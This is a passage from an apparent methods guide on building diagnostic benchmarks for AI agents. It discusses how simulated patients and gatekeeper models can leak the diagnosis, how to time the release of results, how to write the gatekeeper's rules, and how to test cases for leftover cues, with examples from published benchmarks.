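However, withholding these sections makes scoring harder. On day 1, "probable giant cell arteritis, biopsy needed" is a better answer than a confident diagnosis, so the benchmark should accept a ranked list or a probability. Doctors also sometimes keep the diagnosis after a negative biopsy, because the inflammation can be patchy and the surgeon may have removed a healthy stretch of artery. The recorded diagnosis is then a judgement, and the builder should mark it as unconfirmed.

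A benchmark that needs the complete work-up can require the agent to commit to a diagnosis before the biopsy results return, then give it the whole report and let it continue to treatment.

### When the agent orders the decisive test at once

An agent might request the temporal artery biopsy as its first action. This could reflect quick recognition of a typical patient or a habit of ordering whatever test is most likely to contain the answer. To tell these apart, the simulator can require a ranked list of diagnoses with every order and save it before releasing the result. Three agents could then reach the same final answer in different ways:

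| First action | Leading diagnosis before the biopsy | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about chewing and vision, orders blood tests, then the biopsy | Giant cell arteritis | Full credit for diagnosis and for the work-up |
| Orders the biopsy at once, citing age, new headache and jaw pain | Giant cell arteritis | Full credit for diagnosis; a deduction only if it skipped something urgent, such as treatment to protect her sight |
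| Orders the biopsy at once, "to look for a cause" | Migraine | No credit for diagnosis; the biopsy supplied it |

Penalizing every early decisive test would be a mistake. The agent in the second row behaved much as an experienced doctor would, and requiring a fixed order of history, blood tests and biopsy would reward agents for completing steps whether or not they helped with the diagnosis.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) describes a benchmark with a more formal version of this idea. It contains 211 teaching cases about the brain and nervous system, in which a model requests scans, looks at the images and gives four possible diagnoses with probabilities after each turn. Physicians labelled each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary. The benchmark then records two times:

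- the first turn at which the leading diagnosis earns at least two thirds of the available marks
- the first turn at which it does so and the model has also received every essential scan

The benchmark compares when a model names the disease with when it has the evidence that physicians considered necessary. A long gap means that the diagnosis came well before the evidence. If the model doesn't get that evidence within six requests, the benchmark records the case as unreached. The benchmark also removes scans taken after an operation or treatment from the set that a model can request, which prevents one kind of hindsight.

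This measure needs adapting for biopsies. If the physicians label both the blood tests and the biopsy as essential, an agent with a positive biopsy has to keep ordering blood tests that can no longer change the diagnosis. If an agent correctly suspects arteritis and treats it on day 1, its decision also counts as unsupported until the biopsy result arrives. Physicians could instead list which combinations of evidence are enough to start treatment and which are enough to confirm the disease.

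### Cutting the record by time

A time cut releases only what was available by a chosen moment. For results, the relevant time is when the doctors could read them. Suppose the case of the woman with the headache ends on day 4. The surgeon took the biopsy specimen on day 3, so a filter based on collection time would release the report, and the agent would read it two days before her doctors did. On day 4, the simulator can disclose only that a biopsy is pending, and only if the agent ordered one.

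MIMIC-IV's laboratory and microbiology tables store both times, as "charttime" (usually when staff took the specimen) and "storetime" (when the result entered the system). The two are often close together for a blood count but can be days apart for a bacterial culture. A pathology result quoted in a discharge summary has no separate timestamp, so the builder should treat it as part of the hospital course unless another document gives a date.

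Builders also need precise times. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured how often hospital records still showed which of two diagnoses came first. When they rounded the times to whole weeks, 83.3% of the pairs in MIMIC-IV became ties, as did 90.0% in eICU, a database of intensive care patients. If a dataset gives only the week of each event, builders cannot cut the record at day 4.

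Addenda and later reports need their own release times. Suppose a pathology report became available on day 6, and the pathologist added a note on day 10 after a specialist reviewed the slides. The simulator should release the report on day 6 and the note on day 10, as separate documents. If the hospital overwrote the original with the corrected version, the builder can't tell what the doctors read on day 6, so the safe choice is to withhold the whole text until day 10.

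The results of a second biopsy should also be kept separate from the first. If a biopsy of the left temporal artery is normal and a surgeon later samples the right one, an agent that orders "temporal artery biopsy" should receive only the first report. The agent then has to decide for itself whether the negative result justifies another operation.

In a simulation with a clock, results can arrive after a realistic delay. The woman's biopsy took three days from specimen to report, so an agent that orders it on day 1 would get the report on day 4 and have to decide about steroids in the meantime. This moves a real result to an earlier date, which is reasonable for tissue that changes slowly but not for a blood value that changes by the hour.

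### Rebuilding the admission note

Before the current simulations, Van Aken and colleagues (2021) cut discharge summaries back to what doctors could have known at admission, to imitate admission notes. This removes the sections that state the outcome, but the remaining history still comes from a document finished at discharge.

Qiu and colleagues go further and have a language model rewrite the history. Their environment, DiagGym, uses MIMIC-IV and extends the method of MIMIC-CDM to thousands of diseases. They prepare the cases in four steps:

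1. A program extracts the history, physical examination and discharge diagnosis from each summary, and drops patients with no recorded examination.
2. A language model drops patients whose past or current history mentions the discharge diagnosis.
3. The program adds blood tests, cultures and scans from the day before admission, and keeps the earliest result if a test was repeated.
4. To create the agent's opening text, a model reads the record and summarises the patient's state before reaching the hospital. A separate prompt rejects the summary if it directly contains the diagnosis, or if the chief complaint is an operation rather than a symptom.

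The first three steps left 118,478 patient records, and the agent's training set contained 15,324 complete cases. Dropping patients with a previously known diagnosis cleanly solves the problem posed by chronic disease, but it also removes most flares of heart failure, asthma and Crohn's disease, which are common reasons for admission.

The one-day window still includes some late results. If it is based on specimen collection time, it includes the result of a blood culture taken in the emergency department, even though the laboratory identified the bacteria days later.

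The instructions for the opening text forbid test results, treatments and any wording that attributes symptoms to a diagnosis. However, the model that writes the summary is given the patient's record, including how the case ended, so it can select details with hindsight. The final check looks only for a direct statement of the diagnosis.

One published case has a diagnosis of ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and causes internal bleeding. The opening text describes a woman with sudden abdominal pain who was unaware of her pregnancy before this event. It doesn't name the diagnosis, but it reveals the pregnancy, which a doctor meeting her for the first time would have had to suspect and test for. The agent orders a pregnancy test first, which looks like good judgement but may only be a response to the hint. Physicians reviewed the benchmark cases for clinical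 plausibility, but a plausible text can pass that review and still contain such a hint.

A builder who copies the method could hide the hospital course and discharge diagnosis from the model that writes the summary. This would stop the model from adding hindsight of its own, but the summary would still include the hindsight already in the history section, which Zhu and colleagues found can raise scores considerably.

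### Releasing evidence in stages

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) controls the order of evidence instead of rewriting the opening. The method checks whether a model has done the work that each suspected disease requires, and Cao and Chen tested it on 188 difficult lung cases, each with three stages. Before the first stage, a language model checks the patient's presentation for the confirmed diagnosis, and the system deletes any phrase that states it.

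The agent then lists possible diagnoses and orders tests. The system extracts only the matching results from the first set. The agent revises its list and orders more tests before it receives any of the later evidence, including pathology and cultures. Even an agent that orders a biopsy immediately must therefore record two lists of diagnoses before it can read the result. This solves much of the problem of scoring agents that order a decisive test early.

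Poor orders can greatly reduce accuracy. Working from text alone, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 0.30 with its own lists and orders, 0.36 with specialists' lists and orders in the first round, and 0.88 with specialists' work in both rounds. Part of the increase probably comes from better orders, which reveal better evidence. But the specialists' second list may also contain the correct diagnosis, so the increase doesn't measure the value of the evidence alone.

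Two details of the method could distort a case. First, a model selects the later evidence by its relevance to the agent's current diagnoses and orders. This could leave out unexpected findings that a real laboratory would report, such as cancer in a biopsy taken for suspected infection. Second, the system adds image captions to the text of each stage, and captions can contain interpretation. Cao and Chen acknowledge that fixed stages are a simplification, because real results arrive one at a time.

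*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence more finely. It uses a language model to turn 510 published case reports into 5,911 events, each a documented finding with its source. The model also labels events that reveal the diagnosis as needing "protected handling". When the agent makes a request, a gatekeeper returns at most one matching event, the earliest if several match. The gatekeeper's instructions forbid it to interpret findings or reveal the case authors' retrospective conclusions. They don't mention the protected-handling label, so it is unclear how the label affects the release of a biopsy report.

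Leaks of the diagnosis matter less in DiagTrace because the agent receives the final diagnosis at the start. The agent's task is to find the evidence that led to that diagnosis, so a good score reflects skill at choosing requests rather than at diagnosis. The four tested models requested pathology in 74% to 86% of the cases that contained it, which is unsurprising because the diagnosis they were given indicated what the biopsy should show.

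The order of events also follows the article instead of the patient's timeline, but two people who checked the complete sequence for two articles both found that the extracted order differed from the article's too. A simulation builder who wants to withhold events after a given point in time would first have to date them.

The next table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to the temporal artery biopsy. The example is hypothetical because VeriDx covers only lung disease.

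| | DiagGym | VeriDx | DiagTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text | A model summarises the record; a check rejects the summary if it names giant cell arteritis | The original presentation, minus any phrase that states the diagnosis | A model writes a presentation without the diagnosis, but the agent receives the diagnosis separately |
| Agent orders the biopsy first | The simulator invents a result at once | The result waits until the agent has revised its diagnoses | The gatekeeper returns a matching event at once |
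| Source of the result | A model that knows the diagnosis | The case record | The published article |
| Could the result name the disease? | Yes | Yes | Yes, depending on how the protection works |
| Meaning of a correct final diagnosis | Weak evidence if the biopsy named it | The lists from before the biopsy are better evidence | None, because the agent already had it |

DiagGym's result would be the least reliable of the three, because its training data contained examinations, blood tests, cultures and scans but no separate pathology reports. DiagGym may also add a diagnostic conclusion. In a published appendicitis case, the CT report it generated includes the sentence "Findings are compatible with acute appendicitis", and the agent gives that diagnosis in its next message.

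The most useful rule for a builder to copy is VeriDx's, which makes the agent commit to a diagnosis before the decisive evidence arrives. A builder can combine it with DiagGym's exclusion of patients who already had the diagnosis and DiagTrace's limit of one event per request. None of the three requires removing the diagnosis line from pathology reports, so a builder who wants to test whether the agent can interpret the findings has to add that rule.

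### When the answer is outside the case file

An agent with access to other sources can find the diagnosis even if the case has been perfectly edited. Many simulations use published case reports, and an agent with web search could search for an unusual combination of findings and retrieve the original article. A medical reference database can contain the same evidence in a less obvious form.

Ahmed and colleagues measured this effect for rare diseases. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs that also has a profile of typical findings for each disease. Curators build these profiles partly from published case reports. A diagnostic program compares a patient's findings with every profile and ranks the diseases by how well they match. If the patient's own case report contributed to a profile, the program is partly comparing the patient's findings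 with findings from the same report.

The team followed cases through six versions of HPO released between October 2021 and June 2026. The main test used 991 patients from 154 publications that entered HPO during this period. Each patient's list of findings stayed the same across versions. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the correct disease comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0.1 if it comes tenth. The team averaged within each publication first, so that reports on many patients did not dominate.

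| Reference knowledge | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Last version before HPO cited the patient's publication | 0.26 |
| First version that cited it | 0.84 |
| The same later version, without any entry citing that publication | 0.05 |

The last score is lower than the first because removing the paper doesn't restore the old version of HPO. Other diseases had gained entries in the meantime and become stronger competitors. The removal also deleted entries that cited the patient's publication even if other papers supported them.

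To allow for these changes, Ahmed and colleagues compared the score's trend with and without the publication. Between versions, the score rose by 0.582 with the publication and fell by 0.212 without it, so they estimate the publication's effect at about 0.79. In a subset of 868 patients, they deleted only entries that cited no other paper, and the effect was still large, at 0.372.

General growth of the database doesn't explain the result. Patients whose publications were not added to HPO over the same period gained only 0.002, and deleting the publication's evidence about competing diseases had almost no effect. Two other ranking programs showed the same pattern.

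These programs use only the disease profiles, so the numbers don't transfer directly to language models, which draw on many other sources. The team also chose patients whose publications had visibly entered HPO, so 0.79 is not an estimate for a typical benchmark. But the mechanism applies to any agent that searches a collection containing the source of its own test case.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend keeping the patient out of the training data, the patient's publication out of the reference knowledge, and later knowledge out of any test meant to represent an earlier date. For a simulation, this means storing the identifier of every source article, blocking the article and entries derived from it during the test, and publishing the version of each database the agent could use. Running the same cases with and without the block would show how much the agent relies on the blocked material.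 Current medical knowledge can stay available if the test is meant to show that the agent would be useful today.

Blocking search does not prevent leaks from articles that a language model was trained on. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues limited one part of their benchmark to case reports published after January 2025. This works only for models whose training data ends before the reports were published, so the builder has to replace the cases as new models appear.

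Hospital records carry a similar risk if the agent can search other notes. The woman with the headache may return a year later with a broken wrist, and the new note will list "giant cell arteritis, confirmed by biopsy" in her past history. A search of the whole database could find that line while the agent is still working on her first admission, so the time cutoff has to apply to the search index as well as the case file.

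## Instructing a gatekeeper that knows the answer

A builder can set rules in advance for what to withhold, but the simulator has to apply them to requests that an agent can phrase in countless ways. Many simulators use a gatekeeper to do this, and its case file often includes the final diagnosis.

Including the diagnosis in the gatekeeper's instructions helps it stay consistent with the patient's disease when it invents results for tests the real doctors never performed. Suppose the patient with the murmur has aortic stenosis, and the agent orders a cardiac catheterisation (a measurement of pressures inside the heart) that was never done. A gatekeeper that has only the history might invent normal pressures, and an agent that trusted them would rule out the correct diagnosis.

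A gatekeeper that has the diagnosis can reveal part of it without naming it. It might change the wording, for example by writing "ejection murmur" where the file has "systolic murmur". It might also select details that point to the diagnosis. If the patient reported six complaints and the prompt asks for a short answer, the gatekeeper may mention the fainting on the stairs and leave out the sore knee.

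Refusals can be just as informative. A gatekeeper might answer "no" to "Is it pneumonia?" but "I can't reveal the diagnosis" to "Is it aortic stenosis?", which suggests to the agent that the second guess is right. If the gatekeeper refuses with "Please name a specific test, for example an echocardiogram", the agent learns which test to order.

### The rules in SDBench

The 304 case conferences that Nori and colleagues used for SDBench appeared between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn. The gatekeeper, which has the whole case file, is o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians devised its rules:

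- Release only what a clinician could learn from this question or test, without diagnostic impressions, interpretations or hints.
- Withhold imaging until the agent orders it.
- Release a finding that settles the diagnosis only in response to the exact confirmatory test.
- Refuse vague requests. The agent has to order a "CBC" (a complete blood count), because "blood work" is too broad.
- If the file lacks a test, invent a result that fits the case, and don't reveal that it is invented.

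The last rule replaced the pilot version's "Not Available" replies, which hinted at the published work-up. An experiment in *ClinVerse* gives this concern some support. Diagnoses fell in the right disease group in 39.2% of cases when missing tests returned an empty result, and in 35.6% when a trained model predicted the result. *ClinVerse* suggests that the gaps gave hints, but wrong predictions could also have misled the agent, and accuracy on a finer classification was almost the same in both versions (31.9% and 31.7%).

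SDBench also uses a second model to score each final diagnosis, and it adds up the price of the tests. OpenAI's o3, the best model without extra scaffolding, solved 78.6% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850. MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, reached 85.5% in its most accurate version. The 21 physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases. They solved about one in five and spent an average of $2,963.

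### One transcript with the invented answers marked

Nori and colleagues published one transcript that labels each answer as real or synthetic. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. She has Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up around organs such as the kidneys and heart. MAI-DxO diagnosed her correctly, but several of the gatekeeper's answers made this easier.

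The agent gets the first scan results without ordering any scans. When it asks whether the patient has had imaging, the gatekeeper replies with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI. The reply is realistic, because a real doctor could also read earlier reports, but it bypasses the rule that the agent must order imaging to get the results. The agent also pays nothing extra for the scans, because SDBench charges a flat $300 per visit, however many questions the agent asks.

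The agent then asks why the patient takes desmopressin and whether doctors have diagnosed diabetes insipidus. In an answer labelled synthetic, the gatekeeper confirms central diabetes insipidus, a hormone deficiency that Erdheim-Chester disease can cause. This diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion and a strong hint. The gatekeeper may have taken it from the article despite the label, because the labels are only approximate. For example, another answer labelled synthetic repeats a finding, dry mouth, from an earlier answer labelled real.

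The invented test results matter more. After the questions, the agent ranks Erdheim-Chester disease second, behind IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can also thicken the tissue around the kidneys. It orders an IgG4 blood level, and the gatekeeper invents a normal value of 62 mg/dL. The agent then ranks Erdheim-Chester disease first and orders a biopsy and leg X-rays. The gatekeeper invents textbook results for both. The biopsy shows foamy histiocytes with the expected stains, and the X-rays show hardened bone shafts in both legs. In this last round, only the result for a mutation in the BRAF gene comes from the article.

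The findings that changed the agent's ranking came largely from a model that already had the answer, so the correct diagnosis is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, even though a real laboratory might have returned much the same results. One transcript can't show how often this happens.

### What the physician review can detect

Nori and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, both real and synthetic. The reviewers looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that the agent had not ordered, interpretation beyond the objective result, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight responses (1.6%) as potentially problematic. After discussing them as a group, they judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

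This is good evidence that the gatekeeper rarely names the disease. Further evidence is that physicians who used the same gatekeeper solved only about one case in five, despite making about 14 requests per case. They would probably have solved more if its replies often contained the diagnosis.

Even a low leak rate per response adds up over a case. If reviewers find no leaks in 508 responses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit, assuming the responses are independent and the reviewers miss nothing). With 14 responses per case, up to 8% of cases could contain a leak.

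Reviewers who read responses one at a time also can't detect every kind of leak. For example, an IgG4 level of 62 is plausible on its own. To find out whether the gatekeeper tends to invent values that fit the diagnosis, someone would have to compare many invented results with those of real patients, or run the simulator with and without the diagnosis. A reviewer needs the case file to notice a complaint that the gatekeeper left out, and the whole conversation to notice a pattern in its refusals.

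### Four ways to divide the work

A builder can limit these problems by changing which part of the simulator has the diagnosis.

| Design | Where the diagnosis is | What the design prevents | What can still give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with the whole file | In the model that writes every reply | Invented results that contradict the case | Wording, choice of details, refusals, invented results |
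| Separate layers for the patient and the tests | Only in the test layer | A patient who recites scan results or names the disease | Conclusions in the history; invented results |
| A store of cleaned findings that the model may only copy | Not needed during the case | Rewording and invention | Conclusions that the cleaning missed; replies for missing tests |
| A second model that checks each reply | In the checker, if it has to recognise the disease | Slips by the first model | Implicit cues; a visible pattern of rejected replies |

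*ClinVerse* separates information into layers and also checks the patient's replies. Its simulated patient has only what a patient could report, such as symptoms, past illnesses and a personality. The diagnosis and test results are in a hidden layer that never exchanges messages with the agent. When the agent orders a test, a laboratory role copies the result from the hidden layer or, if the record has none, predicts it with a model, ClinLab. A self-check compares each of the patient's replies with what the patient may disclose, and revises or rejects replies that reveal more than that.

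The team tested these boundaries with requests that a simulated patient should not fulfil. In each of 100 cases, they made six attempts to get the diagnosis, examination results or the complete record. This produced 600 responses from each of four versions of the simulator.

| Version | Responses with a suspected disclosure | Disclosure of results when asked about tests | Responses with a refusal |
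|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Two layers, no check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One layer, self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Two layers, self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

Separating the layers reduced disclosures by about 10 percentage points, the self-check by about 22, and both together by more than 41. Two layers without a check still produced disclosures in 36.8% of responses, even though the simulated patient had neither the diagnosis nor the test results. This is probably because the count includes objective findings that nothing in the case supports. A simulated patient that has no blood results can make some up when an agent asks for them.

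These rates are approximate, because a program labelled the responses by matching words and no clinician read them. The program could miss a paraphrase or count a harmless sentence. Ordinary agents seldom make such requests. In 98 normal consultations, the language model Qwen3-32B asked the patient 393 questions, and only two were for a diagnosis or result that the patient could not give. But the same environment is used to train agents, and rewarding correct diagnoses could teach an agent to make such requests more often.

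The stress test covered only the simulated patient. ClinLab learned to predict missing laboratory values from the rest of the record, including the diagnoses and the hospital course, so its predictions can contain hints about the diagnosis that checking the patient's wording would not catch. When the team replaced 20% of the recorded values with ClinLab's predictions, accuracy for the disease group rose from 26.0% to 28.3%. Such hints would be expected to raise accuracy, but this increase is small compared with the variation between runs.

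A separate checking model needs to see the diagnosis so that it can recognise synonyms and abbreviations. It only accepts or rejects replies, so the diagnosis can't directly affect their wording. After a rejection, the model that wrote the reply should rewrite it without telling the agent, because a visible rejection could show the agent that its question was close to the answer.

### Simulators that only repeat the record

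In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a copy-only simulator to test 15 models on 468 cases. A language model first sorted each case into six sections and was instructed to leave out the final diagnosis and any suggestive conclusion. The simulator finds the entry that matches a request and returns it word for word. It ignores requests such as "Tell me everything" and is instructed never to reveal the diagnosis.

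Copying also gives an agent that requests the evidence the same sentences as a model that receives the whole record at once, so wording can't explain a difference in their scores. On average, the models were 12.75 percentage points less accurate when they had to request the evidence.

The cleaning is the weak point, because a validator checked each case for missing sections and invented details but not for leftover conclusions. If the source contained "murmur consistent with aortic stenosis", the phrase would pass this check and the simulator would copy it. But the text is fixed, so a builder can have someone search it for conclusions once and use the result in every later run.

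In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) set out to build a simulated patient that never invents facts. They compared two systems on 254 fictional cases written by physicians, each with an opening statement and a set of further answers. The simulator's prompt contains only these two texts and the date, so it doesn't include the diagnosis unless the case author wrote it into one of them. The simulated patient has to pick the most suitable answer, mention symptoms only when asked, and add nothing.

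But the same prompt makes the simulator invent facts. If the prepared answers don't cover a question, it has to reply with something like "No, I haven't" or "I don't know", and it may approximate how long a symptom has lasted. "No" is a clinical finding, so if an aortic stenosis case leaves out fainting by mistake, the agent could learn that the patient has never fainted and give less weight to the correct diagnosis. The simulator used by Zhan and colleagues has the same problem, because one of its standard replies for missing information is "The patient denies this symptom".

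A default "no" is also an implicit cue. The patient can only say yes to symptoms the author thought worth including, so every "yes" is probably relevant. Authors can reduce both problems by answering a standard list of questions for every case, including questions about symptoms unrelated to the disease.

Kozlova and colleagues report no leak rate, but their results suggest that the simulated patient often had little diagnostic information left to withhold. GPT-5, instructed only to act as a doctor and make a diagnosis, completed an average of 0.66 exchanges with the patient per case and still scored 86.6%. The developers' own system averaged 11.85 exchanges and scored 91.3%. These scores may be too high because the developers ran the study themselves, an automated judge scored the answers, and an answer with several diagnoses counted as correct if one of them was right. Even so, if the opening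 statement and its attachments are enough to diagnose most patients, strict rules for later replies make little difference.

For most benchmarks, a store of cleaned findings is the safest starting point. The builder can add invented results for routine tests and keep the diagnosis out of the model that talks to the agent. A single model that has the whole file is easier to set up and handles unexpected requests better, but it is the hardest design to check.

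### An echocardiogram for the patient with the murmur

Suppose the agent has read the description of the murmur and orders an echocardiogram. The order is exact, so the gatekeeper should return the result. In this invented example, the result on file is "Severe aortic stenosis. Peak velocity 4.6 m/s, mean gradient 52 mmHg, valve area 0.7 cm²."

If the gatekeeper releases the first sentence, the agent receives both the diagnosis and its severity. The second sentence contains only measurements.

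| Measurement | This patient | Healthy adult, roughly | Usual cut-off for severe stenosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak velocity: the fastest blood flow through the valve | 4.6 m/s | 1 to 2 m/s | 4.0 m/s or more |
| Mean gradient: the average pressure difference across the valve while the heart pumps | 52 mmHg | A few mmHg | 40 mmHg or more |
| Valve area: the size of the opening | 0.7 cm² | 3 to 4 cm² | 1.0 cm² or less |

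Cardiologists have used these cut-offs for years, but guidelines change, so a builder should check the current edition before using them to score an agent.

All three values are in the severe range. They are raw observations, but together they establish aortic stenosis, and a capable agent will recognise it at once. Releasing them is fair for the same reason as releasing the spinal fluid culture. If the case is meant to test diagnosis from the examination, the simulator should record the agent's leading diagnosis before releasing the echocardiogram.

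The agent has more to work out when the measurements disagree. Suppose the peak velocity is 3.4 m/s, the mean gradient 28 mmHg and the valve area 0.8 cm². The area is in the severe range for stenosis, but the other two values aren't. A weak heart may be pushing too little blood through a very narrow valve, or someone may have measured the area wrongly. If the gatekeeper replied "severe aortic stenosis", the agent wouldn't have to resolve the disagreement, which is the hardest part of the case.

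The choice of measurements in a report can also hint at the diagnosis. Sonographers often calculate the valve area only when they suspect a narrowed valve, so a report that includes it suggests that diagnosis. Where the records allow it, the gatekeeper should return the same items for every echocardiogram, such as the heart's pumping function and the flow through each valve, and give the valve area only if the agent asks for it.

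If the record has no echocardiogram, a gatekeeper that has the diagnosis will probably invent typical numbers for severe disease. A formula can catch some errors in these numbers. The peak pressure difference in mmHg is roughly four times the square of the peak velocity in metres per second, so 4.6 m/s corresponds to about 85 mmHg. The mean pressure difference has to be lower than the peak, so 52 mmHg is plausible and 90 is not. This check catches numbers that contradict each other, but not numbers that are too typical.

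For a decisive test, it is better to prepare the result in advance, have a cardiologist check it, and store it so that every agent receives the same numbers. Otherwise, the gatekeeper can reply that the result is pending. An agent might infer that the real doctors never did the test, but this gives away less than an invented answer would.

### Rules for the prompt

Rules in a prompt reduce leaks but can't eliminate them. ClinDEF's examiner replied "partial dislocation" despite an instruction not to name diseases. A builder should therefore keep as much revealing information as possible out of the gatekeeper's file and use rules like these to protect what remains.

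| Rule for the gatekeeper | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Copy recorded findings word for word, except for conclusions. | "Systolic murmur" becomes "ejection murmur". |
| Give measurements and descriptions. Leave out any disease named as their cause. | The echocardiogram result begins with "severe aortic stenosis". |
| Answer only the question asked, but include every entry that matches it. | The reply mentions the fainting and drops the sore knee. |
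| Release scan findings only for an order that names the scan and the body part. If asked about earlier scans, say only whether they took place. | The agent collects three scan reports by asking about the patient's past. |
| Give the same refusal to every question about whether a particular disease explains the current illness. | The agent gets "no" for pneumonia and a refusal for aortic stenosis. |
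| When refusing a vague request, don't suggest a test. | The refusal tells the agent to order an echocardiogram. |
| If the file doesn't mention a symptom, reply that this is unknown. | The agent learns that the patient has never fainted, which nobody recorded. |
| For tests that can settle the diagnosis, return only stored results. If there is none, reply that the result is pending. | The gatekeeper invents a biopsy that fits the answer. |

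## Testing how much the text still gives away

After editing the findings and writing the gatekeeper's rules, a builder still has to measure how much of the diagnosis the text gives away. Rereading the cases is not enough, because some cues appear only across many cases, for example if patients with appendicitis have longer abdominal examinations than everyone else. Five tests cover most of the problem, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest:

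1. Search the text for the diagnosis, its synonyms and its abbreviations.
2. Ask a model to diagnose the patient from one section alone.
3. Compare scores on the case text with scores on presentation-time information, meaning what staff had documented when the patient arrived, before any work-up.
4. Run the same cases with the original findings and with the rewritten ones.
5. Ask clinicians whether they can still solve the case.

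A simulator that invents test results needs a test of its own as well.

### Searching for names, synonyms and abbreviations

The search should cover every text the agent could receive, including stored results and the names of tests. For aortic stenosis, the search terms would include "aortic valve stenosis", "narrowed aortic valve", the abbreviation "AS", and "TAVR", a procedure that replaces the valve through a catheter. A person has to check the matches because short abbreviations produce false ones. "AS" matches the word "as" if the program ignores capitalization, and "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination.

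A language model can catch paraphrases that the list lacks. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* used Llama-3-70B to check whether any part of the diagnosis was "mentioned, discussed, or suggested" in each radiology case. The word "suggested" makes this filter very strict, because an accurate description of a scan often suggests the disease. A builder who uses such a prompt should ask separately about the name of the diagnosis and about hints, since the name should be deleted but a hint may be fair evidence.

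Filters that look only for names miss many diagnosis words. Zhu and colleagues generated opening texts from hospital records with the instructions published for DiagGym, then applied DiagGym's filter. It rejected 34.6% of the texts for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Some of these words were probably harmless, because patients arrive with known illnesses. Diagnosis words appeared even in 32% of the texts that the team built from triage records and the patients' earlier history.

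Once the search has found a name, the builder can delete it or replace it with a placeholder, but deletion is safer. Zhu and colleagues trained a text classifier, a simple program that learns which words go with which diagnosis, and it picked the right diagnosis for 49.1% of the unmasked summaries. Its accuracy rose to 52.5% when they replaced diagnosis words with a placeholder, and was 49.5% when they deleted the words. Placeholders probably raised accuracy because they show how often and where a text named the diagnosis, which differs between diseases.

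The choice made almost no difference to the two language models compared, so the placeholders in MIMIC-CDM may have done little harm. But a builder who audits a masked dataset with a classifier could get a misleading result. Deletion avoids this problem, as long as the editor also removes the leftover words around the diagnosis, such as "consistent with acute".

### Diagnosing from one section alone

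A section-alone test measures how well a model can diagnose from one part of the case, such as the physical examination without the history or test results. The idea comes from research on natural language inference, a standard task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. If the premise is "A dog is running across a field", then "An animal is outdoors" is true, "The dog is asleep" is false, and "The dog is chasing a rabbit" could be either.

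In natural language inference, a program must decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that a classifier can often give the right answer without seeing the premise. Theirs was right for 67% of the hypotheses in SNLI, the best-known dataset, where always giving the most common answer scores 34%. It could do this because the paid workers who wrote a true, a false and an open hypothesis for each premise took shortcuts, such as adding "nobody" to make a sentence false or replacing "dog" with "animal" to make it true.

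In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their program did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. On one, it also beat the best published result from programs that read both sentences.

Medical expertise doesn't prevent such cues. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) tested a dataset in which physicians wrote hypotheses about real intensive care patients. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 62.6, compared with 33.3 for guessing. To write a false hypothesis, the physicians often described good health, which is rare in intensive care, using phrases such as "normal heart rhythm".

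*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict labels from hypotheses written by language models, without seeing the premises, and that a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked well on another's. The people who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and the medical dataset knew the intended answer while writing. Similarly, a doctor finishing a discharge summary knows the diagnosis, and a model rewriting findings may have it in its prompt.

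Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the test in four steps, which a builder can apply to patient cases:

1. Choose the section to test, for example the physical examination.
2. Cut every case in the training set and the test set down to that section.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training cases.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test cases.

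Training usually takes thousands of cases. With only a few hundred, the builder can ask an existing language model for the diagnosis instead, but that model will not have learned patterns specific to this dataset, such as the longer abdominal examinations. With either method, the score should be compared with the score from giving every patient the most common diagnosis. Answering "appendicitis" for every patient in MIMIC-CDM would be right 40% of the time, so a score of 45% from one section alone would be weak evidence that the section gives away the diagnosis.

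A high score is harder to interpret in medicine than in language research, because a section of a patient record is supposed to contain evidence about the disease, while a hypothesis without its premise should contain no evidence about the answer. Similarly, Poliak and colleagues wrote that a high score might be justifiable if it came from knowledge about the world rather than quirks of the data.

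In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, models diagnosed patients from the findings in brain MRI reports. Accuracy per patient was 87.1% when they gave one diagnosis and 97.6% when they gave three. Some of this accuracy may come from conclusions in the findings text, but a radiologist can also recognise many brain diseases from the images, so an accurate description should often be enough for a diagnosis.

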